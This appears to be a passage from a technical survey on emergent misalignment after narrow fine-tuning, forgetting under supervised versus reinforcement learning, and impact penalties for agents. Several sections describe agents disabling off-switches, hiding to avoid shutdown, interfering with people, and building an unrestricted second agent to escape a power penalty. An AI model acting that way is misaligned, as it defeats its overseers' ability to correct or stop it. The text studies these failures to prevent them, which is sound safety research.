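Soligo and co-authors (2026) explain this by comparing two ways of fitting the same data. A model trained on bad medical advice can become harmful only in medicine, or harmful in general. They reached the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty on prompts from other domains. But the general solution is more efficient, meaning it has more effect for a given parameter norm (here, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights). It is also more stable. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same work found the penalty's protection fragile, because harm spreads again after very little training without it.

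A model with two adjustable weights shows how this can happen. Each unit of weight g adds 3 points of harmfulness to answers on every subject. Each unit of weight m adds 1 point only to medical answers. The training data require 3 points in medical answers, so 3g + m must equal 3.

| | Smallest change in weights | Narrow change |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0.9 | 0 |
| m | 0.3 | 3 |
| Parameter norm | 0.95 | 3 |
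| Harm in medical answers | 3 | 3 |
| Harm in other answers | 2.7 | 0 |

The narrow change is more than three times as large in weights but changes behaviour much less. The example also suggests why the penalty's protection doesn't last. If training continues without the penalty, the gradient moves g three times as fast as m. For every 10 points of harm this further training adds to medical answers, it adds 9 to answers everywhere else.

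Nadaf found something that behaves like g in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. He had the model read the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations overlapped strongly across four unrelated domains. When he removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the shared directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so it did not produce a narrow solution. Removing them from the weight gradient instead had no effect.

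He also measured how steeply a behavioural loss rises along weight directions taken from already misaligned models. These directions had about seven times the total curvature of random ones, so a small step along them changes behaviour unusually fast. This fits the efficiency explanation well, though all the measurements come from one model.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. None gave clearly better behaviour outside finance at an equal or lower training loss. One would expect this if the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. But it is only weak evidence that no schedule would lead ordinary training to the narrow solution, since it covers one model and one domain.

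In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give a reason to doubt the simplest version of the explanation. In the two-weight example, harm elsewhere grows in step with medical harm from the first update, but when they trained models on insecure code, broad harm came late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 but was not yet significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. Across the seven runs with broad harm, stopping before it appeared preserved an average of 93% of what the model had learned. Only two of twelve open models became misaligned in both of their runs.

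A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small increase, and insecure code is a fairly weak trigger, so the delay may be shorter than it appears. Schreiber and Goldstein also found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. However, Kaczér and colleagues produced a strong effect with medical advice in a model with 7 billion. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) saw no clear relationship with size in eight models trained on thirteen datasets. Early stopping is still worth trying because it has almost no downside.

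### Where to apply a penalty

Kaczér and colleagues compared several safeguards that a trainer can apply during fine-tuning. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B, from single runs on bad medical advice:

| Safeguard | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| Penalty on distance between activations | 20.21% | 51.27% |
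| KL penalty on the training examples | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 5% selected general examples mixed in | 1.48% | 52.35% |

The activation penalty did almost nothing at the strength Kaczér and colleagues chose. The KL penalty worked, but it also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. They computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data, where the model is supposed to change, whereas Soligo and co-authors had penalised change on other domains. In a harmless test, Kaczér and colleagues redefined the arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model solved 30–38% of these problems without a penalty and at most 1% with the KL penalty. The same penalty did not hinder learning when they trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, so how much it hinders learning depends on how far the training answers differ from what the model would have said anyway.

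The general examples worked best because the model then had to answer ordinary questions well in addition to fitting the medical data. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that the original model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. They left out refusals, which had made answers less coherent. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models trained to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. Refusals could fall in unrelated areas too, and a small set of examples from the affected areas largely restored them.

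### RL's Razor

Harmless fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities it had before, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it learns from answers it generates during training.

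The experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning reward recorded only success or failure, and there was no KL penalty. Each method was run with many settings and judged by its best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly level under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

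To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy case in which a small network labels pictures of handwritten digits. Any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so a picture of a 4 may get the label 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The network first learned both this task and how to recognise pictures of clothes. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

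Many different networks can be equally accurate on such a task. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02, and training raises the total for even digits from 0.90 to 0.99.

| New probabilities | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|
| Each even digit 0.198, each odd digit 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| "0" 0.986, each other even digit 0.001, each odd digit 0.002 | 3.66 | 1.63 |

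Reinforcement learning tends towards the upper row, which keeps the old proportions, as Jeffrey's rule does. A trainer who labels every even digit "0" pushes the network towards the lower row. Shenfeld and colleagues ran about 500 variations of each method and checked how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change could explain:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
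| KL(new‖old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Distance between activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Size of weight change, three versions | 0.34–0.58 |

One of the three weight measures used the Fisher matrix and still reached only 0.58. For the language models, KL(old‖new) explained 71% of the variation. Another network was trained by supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network. It forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so what the network learned to output mattered more than the algorithm.

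They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the way each round in effect conditions the current policy on success and then fits the network to the result. They prove that, under conditions neural networks do not generally meet, repeating this leads to the policy with the smallest KL(new‖old) from the starting point among policies that always succeed. The best predictor in the experiments was instead KL(old‖new), but the difference hardly matters here because Jeffrey's rule minimises both divergences at any accuracy below 100%.

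It is odd that KL divergence on the new task predicts what happens on other tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for it. The relationship cannot hold in every case. In the two-weight example, the general and narrow changes produce the same medical answers, so they have the same KL divergence on medical questions, although only the general change spreads harm everywhere. A low KL divergence on the new task is therefore a useful sign that a model has kept its skills, but it cannot show that a harmful lesson has stayed narrow.

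### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering its average on other tasks.

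They then looked for the cause by removing parts of GRPO. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, without GRPO's advantage estimates, learned less but forgot little. This left the use of on-policy data as the remaining explanation. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of every pass through the data.

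Chen and colleagues use a toy case in which one bell curve stands for old knowledge and another for the new task, which the trained policy has to cover. If the policy is a single curve, the objective that corresponds to reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than the supervised one, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge instead of 0.64. If the policy already has two curves, reinforcement learning can move one and leave the other almost untouched, whereas the supervised objective takes probability from the old curve and loses 0.12 of the overlap. They think the two-curve policy is more like a real language model. When they moved the new task further from the old knowledge, reinforcement learning began to forget as well.

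Both teams credit on-policy data, and neither thinks that a KL penalty is what protects old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues had not even used one. Their disagreement is about whether KL distance explains the forgetting. Chen and colleagues report these figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on general-knowledge questions:

| Source of training answers | KL(old‖new) | Average drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
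| The model before training, correct answers only | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| A larger model, correct answers only | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| The model during training (GRPO) | 0.4 | 0.5 points |

GRPO has the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* would predict, but of the two supervised methods, the one with the larger divergence forgets less. Across all runs on two small models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. This correlation is hard to interpret because it pools tasks whose typical divergences range from below 1 to above 1,000. The reversed order of the supervised methods is a stronger objection because it occurs within one task, although the divergences there were estimated from 100 examples.

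The top row poses another problem for the theory. Correct answers sampled from the original model follow the KL-closest successful distribution, which is the kind of target the digit network learned from successfully. Yet the language model forgot a great deal. Its divergence was also several times GRPO's, so it probably fitted its five sampled answers per question too closely instead of learning the distribution behind them. If so, a good target is not enough, and the trainer also has to measure the model that training produced.

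### Tests and objections from 2026

*GFT* (2026) supports *RL's Razor*: in its experiments on mathematical models, supervised fine-tuning moved furthest from the original model and forgot most, while GRPO stayed close. By contrast, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B kept more old skills even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. It also preserved about 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% for supervised fine-tuning. But they measured the divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, and their reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so this does not directly test the earlier result. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also concludes that no single measure of drift fully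 explains forgetting, and puts more weight on which situations the model encounters in training.

A more basic objection is that researchers may have chosen poor settings for supervised fine-tuning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) repeats experiments from a later paper by Shenfeld and co-authors and finds that supervised runs with similar gains can differ substantially in how much they forget. Lower learning rates help reduce forgetting. The objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs over a range of learning rates, than to studies that used one setting. Chen and colleagues did try a lower rate, which reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task.

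Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual math problems from the training set. The model kept learning to solve new problems, but it increasingly forgot how to solve others, and the share it could solve within 32 attempts declined.

### What to measure, and on which prompts

A practitioner who wants to know whether fine-tuning stayed narrow needs at least four sets of prompts, and should run them on the original model as well as on several checkpoints:

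| Prompts | Measurements | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The new task | Success and KL(old‖new) | Whether one run changed the model more than another for the same gain |
| Unrelated subjects | Rates of several kinds of harm | Emergent misalignment |
| Unrelated subjects, presented like the training data | The same rates | Harm that appears only in a familiar context |
| General skills | Accuracy and coherence | Forgetting |

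The unrelated prompts should not be ones that the trainer used for a penalty or mixed into the training data, since the model was trained directly to behave well on those. The prompts that resemble the training data matter because some safeguards hide misalignment behind contextual triggers instead of removing it, as Domingues and colleagues note.

A single rate of harm is not enough to tell whether fine-tuning has stayed narrow. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most studies use, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores on those questions, their largest difference in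 any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what chance would produce.

Evaluators should score coherence separately because harm scores usually exclude garbled answers. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26 percentage points on average, so its harm scores describe a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers. Training a control model on the same prompts with good answers also helps separate the effect of the harmful lesson from the effect of fine-tuning itself. If a penalty kept the lesson narrow, the practitioner should train a copy a little further without the penalty and repeat the tests on unrelated subjects, especially if customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

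## Choosing a penalty on an agent's impact

Someone who fine-tunes a model can at least compare its answers before and after. An agent that moves through a room or runs a factory changes things outside itself, so its designer may subtract a penalty for change from its reward. At each step, the agent then receives

reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here d measures how far the present state s is from the baseline b, and λ is the price per unit.

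Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why a penalty works better than a ban. A robot crossing a room can walk round a vase with a small delay, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Breaking either is irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out omelettes. A suitable penalty outweighs the time saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for making the omelette. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the same formula for far more powerful machines. They add that the task reward should have an upper limit, since otherwise the machine might accept a huge penalty in exchange for an even larger reward.

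The designer has to choose b, d and λ, and each choice has its own typical failures.

### Comparing with the starting state

As Amodei and colleagues warned, an agent penalized for differences between the world and its starting state also resists changes made by people. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld, a small board on which a program moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward at a goal square, which it can reach just as fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi changes the world from its starting state, so an agent penalized for options lost since then takes the dish off the belt.

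This is called interference, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact test for it. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the side-effects term. If some policy then scores better than the default policy (for example, doing nothing), the agent has an incentive to interfere.

### Comparing with never having acted

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop them. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the machine on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggest sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

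This baseline fails in another gridworld, where a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a one-time reward of 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent may be penalized for it at every remaining step. If the penalty is 1 point a step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase safe. It therefore takes the vase off, collects the 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt.

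Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that offsetting gets more harmful with time, because people make decisions that rely on the earlier change. A robot that built a footbridge last year would have a reason to remove it today, even if people now cross it every morning.

### Comparing with doing nothing from now on

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid offsetting. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current state. It therefore incurs the penalty for a change only once, when it makes the change. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so putting it back doesn't reduce the penalty.

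The new difficulty is that an action's effects can be delayed. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still intact, and when it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent now incurs a penalty for dropping it.

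Rollouts do not solve every problem with delayed effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' later paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so it has no incentive to go back and close the door. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a desirable one.

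| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it away from the person | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Closes it |
| Never having acted | Leaves it alone | Puts the vase back to break | Closes it |
| Doing nothing from now on | Leaves it alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Leaves it open |

None of the three baselines gives the right behaviour in every column. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and changing the task reward to prevent offsetting. If the agent earns reward for every step on which the vase is intact, rather than for rescuing it, it loses reward by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects of the finished state. Some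 tasks have no finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after its work is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues propose using causal information. The agent would leave the consequences of its goal alone, such as the vase being intact, and could undo anything else it had caused, such as the open door. This resembles a solution to the Yale shooting problem and has a similar drawback, because someone has to supply the causes. They also don't know how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state.

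### When doing nothing is dangerous or unpredictable

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if its driver does nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize an agent at the wheel for spilling it. Lindner and colleagues add that the other inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. The designer could replace "do nothing" with "follow the road", but would then have to find a sensible default for every kind of task.

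Rollouts have a related flaw. If an agent considers jumping over a gap, the simulation has it jump and then do nothing, so the simulated agent never prepares to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

Random events cause a further problem. Suppose a person walks through the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to let the vase break when the person is about to knock it over, and not to break it at other times. The agent therefore has to know what would have happened on this occasion, and they see no clear way to find that out except in a simulator.

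Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities instead, because in a chaotic world almost any action changes the course of events. In their example, an AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this decides a very close election. They don't think this should count as a high impact, since nobody could have predicted it. But a comparison of probabilities can miss interference. If the person knocks the vase over 10% of the time, an agent could catch it every time and break it itself on one in nine of the other occasions, and the vase would still break 10% of the time.

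### Measuring features of the world

The measure d also needs choosing. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world with a very long list of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that a machine could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. Writing V for a complete list of values, one version of the penalty is

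R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if it is off)|

This formula can give a low value even when the AI has a large impact. With 20 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", there are about a million possible lists, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI forces ten of the features to be "yes" and leaves the others to chance, 1,024 lists remain possible, each with a probability of about 0.001. R is then only about 0.001, although the AI controls half the features. The total variation between the two distributions is 0.999. The problem gets worse with billions of features. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula might work. Comparing the features one at a time would also catch this case.

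Any such measure also depends on which features are on the list and how much weight each gets. Naiff and Goel retell an example of Armstrong's in which an AI finds that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this is a far larger impact than killing every human being. A designer who disagrees has to add people to the list and give them more weight. That means specifying some of what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

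### Measuring lost options

Another approach is to ask what the agent can still bring about. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.904, and one that the agent can never reach has 0. The simplest penalty, unreachability, is 1 − R(s; b), so it charges for how hard it is to get from the present state to the baseline.

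Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a problem with this measure using a box that blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the quicker one. The measure also penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

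Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states z:

d(s, b) = average over z of max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0)

A box in the corner puts many more states out of reach than a box on the right, so the agent now takes the longer route. The measure is still not proportional to the damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each either intact or broken, and ignore discounting. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, because in half of them that vase is intact. Breaking a second removes half of what is left:

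| Vases broken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.999 | almost exactly 1 |

Under this measure, the penalty for breaking one vase is as large as the penalty for breaking the other 99, so an agent whose task requires it to break ten has almost no reason to spare the rest. The measure also gives every state equal weight, although people care much more about some states than others. And it ignores the harm done in reaching a state, so a state that the agent could reach in one step by doing something terrible counts as easy to reach.

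The future-task approach starts from a reason for caring about options at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. It replaces the penalty with a bonus:

bonus = β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^Nᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be to reach state i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take to reach i from s, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise.

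In this simple form, the bonus leads to interference. Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two states, in which the agent moves irreversibly from the first to the second if it does nothing, but can choose to stay in the first. With γ = 0.99, it stays unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next goal. They therefore replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(b), so that the agent gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. If a goal is six steps from the baseline, the agent gets at most 0.99⁶, or 0.941, for being able to reach it. It gets this maximum when it is two steps from the goal, and 0.904 when it is ten steps away.

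In deterministic settings, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it has the same blind spots unless the designer chooses F carefully. The paper's experiments treat all goal states as equally likely.

### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things the agent might have to do. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

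reward − λ · PENALTY / SCALE

PENALTY = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose a robot must cross a room and has three auxiliary goals: delivering parcels, tidying shelves and arranging flowers in a vase. It can go straight across and break the vase, or walk round it.

| | Parcels | Shelves | Flowers | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
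| Cut across | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Walk round | 9.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.033 |

SCALE is 24. Walking round incurs a small penalty because the time it takes leaves the robot slightly worse placed for everything else. If the short way earns 0.1 more reward, the robot walks round only when λ · (0.25 − 0.033) exceeds 0.1, so λ must be more than about 0.46.

If the designer leaves out the flowers, the penalty is 0 for cutting across and 0.7/18, or 0.039, for walking round. The robot then breaks the vase at any λ, and a higher λ strengthens its preference for doing so. If she lists the flowers twice, the penalty is 0.40 for cutting across and 0.03 for walking round, and the robot walks round once λ exceeds 0.27. SCALE corrects for a change of units that affects all the goals equally, but not for how many of them involve the vase. Someone has to decide which things matter and how much, as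 with the weights in Lewis's comparison of possible worlds.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas attainable utility also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues penalize even useful gains because people must be able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would get the agent switched off, hiding would increase its ability to achieve nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

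Even then, the designer needs rollouts. Suppose people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing the two over a single step therefore gives a penalty of only 1. If a rollout continues until the agent is switched off, the penalty is 250.

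Penalizing gains also discourages helpful actions. Suppose the vase is about to fall and the robot can catch it. Doing nothing leaves the three goals at 10, 8 and 0, while catching the vase leaves them at 10, 8 and 6. PENALTY is 6, as it was for breaking the vase, but SCALE is now 18. The scaled penalty is therefore 0.33 for saving the vase, compared with 0.25 for breaking it.

Attainable utility, relative reachability and the future-task bonus all measure what the agent itself can do. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task bonus as a reward based on the agent's "own ability" to complete later tasks. A robot that locks a cupboard and keeps the key loses no options, though everyone else does. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in which an agent that must not become more powerful builds a second agent without that restriction. The penalty covers the first agent's abilities, so the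 second agent's power may not count. Penalties on features of the world do not have this loophole, because they apply to a change whichever machine caused it.

### Setting λ

The value of 0.46 applies only to the vase example. If the designer doubled all the task rewards, λ would have to double too. Turner and colleagues suggest thinking of λ, loosely, as how wrong the designer believes the task reward might be. In their gridworlds, the agent never reaches the goal if λ is above 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 but ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so the agent's net reward is 1 − λ.

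Since nobody knows the right λ in advance, the paper suggests starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. A post about the paper, *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, calls this kind of gradual loosening "experimentally supported". The agent is expected to do nothing at first, then do its job carefully, and become dangerous only if the designer keeps lowering λ.

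Whether there is a careful stage in between depends on the plans available to the agent. Suppose a careful plan earns 0.6 with an impact of 1, a dangerous plan earns 1, and doing nothing earns 0 with no impact:

| Impact of the dangerous plan | Agent does nothing | Agent chooses the careful plan | Agent chooses the dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | λ above 0.60 | λ from 0.044 to 0.60 | λ below 0.044 |
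| 1.7 | λ above 0.60 | λ from 0.57 to 0.60 | λ below 0.57 |
| 1.6 | λ above 0.625 | Never | λ below 0.625 |

In the top row, a designer who starts at λ = 1 and keeps halving it finds the careful plan at 0.5 and can stop there. In the middle row, the same procedure takes her straight from an idle agent to a dangerous one. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower λ a million times without effect and then skip the safe range at the next step. Smaller steps would help in the middle row, but in the bottom row no λ makes the agent choose the careful plan, because the dangerous plan earns more per unit of impact.

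A hard limit on impact would work better here. An agent that maximises reward among plans with an impact of at most 1.2 chooses the careful plan in all three rows. If the designer starts the limit at zero and raises it in steps of less than 0.6, she cannot miss the careful plan. But she would have to know that 0.6 is small enough, and she lacked the same kind of knowledge about λ. The advice to start with a cautious setting therefore works only if the measure puts a wide gap between useful plans and disastrous ones.

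It also works only if the measure counts the harm. Without the flowers on its list, the robot would break the vase even at λ = 1,000,000, so starting with a high λ would not prevent the harm. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice when she has left the safe range, since an agent could foresee long-term effects that she cannot.

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a safe range exists for very capable machines. People would report and discuss anything such a machine visibly did, which might influence economic policy or the future of AI, so any useful action might count as a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty instead of reducing the penalty on every effect.

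In one of their examples, two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each is required to have a low impact only in the case where the other is switched off. The laser would then miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate would change very little. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if either AI learns that the other is on, so it would not suit robots that can observe their surroundings.

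Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask a person before taking any action that would have a large impact. This use of the penalty depends less on the exact value of λ. The robot would then ask before cutting across the room, but also before catching a falling vase.

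## Testing low-impact agents

An agent that does nothing causes no side effects and interferes with no one, so a test has to measure task completion separately from side effects. It also has to check for interference, which shows up only in environments where something changes without the agent. For example, a robot that avoids breaking vases in an empty room may still take someone's sushi off a conveyor belt. The test's measure of side effects should not be used in training, since the agent could then learn to avoid only the side effects the test counts.

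### Gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested their attainable-utility penalty in five gridworlds, each with a different bad effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and the researchers deducted 2 points, which it never saw, if it caused the bad effect. It therefore scored 1 for completing the task without the bad effect, 0 for doing nothing, and −1 for completing the task but causing the bad effect.

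| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, penalizing only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
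| Same, without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Relative reachability failed two tests here, in a version that compared the world with one where the agent had never acted and penalized only losses. The same settings cause the same two failures in the attainable-utility agent. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their own settings, but they did not run that version. Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures passed the tests for interference, offsetting and sensitivity to the size of the damage when they used the stepwise inaction baseline. They also found that unreachability failed the crate test with every baseline.

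The auxiliary goals were random, so nobody had told the agent that crates or people mattered. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough. Their explanation is that an action such as wedging a crate in a corner makes many different goals harder to achieve.

However, the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. The version that learned by trial and error left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, which is too high for it to reach the goal in other worlds.

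In a later paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that the future-task bonus with a baseline also avoided both interference and side effects. All these worlds are tiny, and their designers built them to expose faults they had already thought of, so passing these tests is a minimum requirement.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces an environment meant to produce side effects that nobody planned. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Many levels also contain fragile green patterns that are worth no points, and a small disturbance can spread through them.

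To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run a copy of the level without the agent. They then sample 1,000 successive states from each version and compare how often each square contains a green cell. The score is roughly the amount of green that would have to move to make the two versions match, multiplied by a measure of how far it would have to move. Because they compare averages, they don't need to know exactly what would have happened in a level with random events. They consider it cheating for a penalty used in training to single out green cells.

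Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility in SafeLife, which has billions of states. They let the agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress each observation into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared this agent with one that had no penalty and one that lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting value.

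| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty | Simple penalty, compared with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
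| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because only the agent changed anything, so distance from the start was close to the test score. Attainable utility had its clearest advantage in the last task, where the world also changed on its own.

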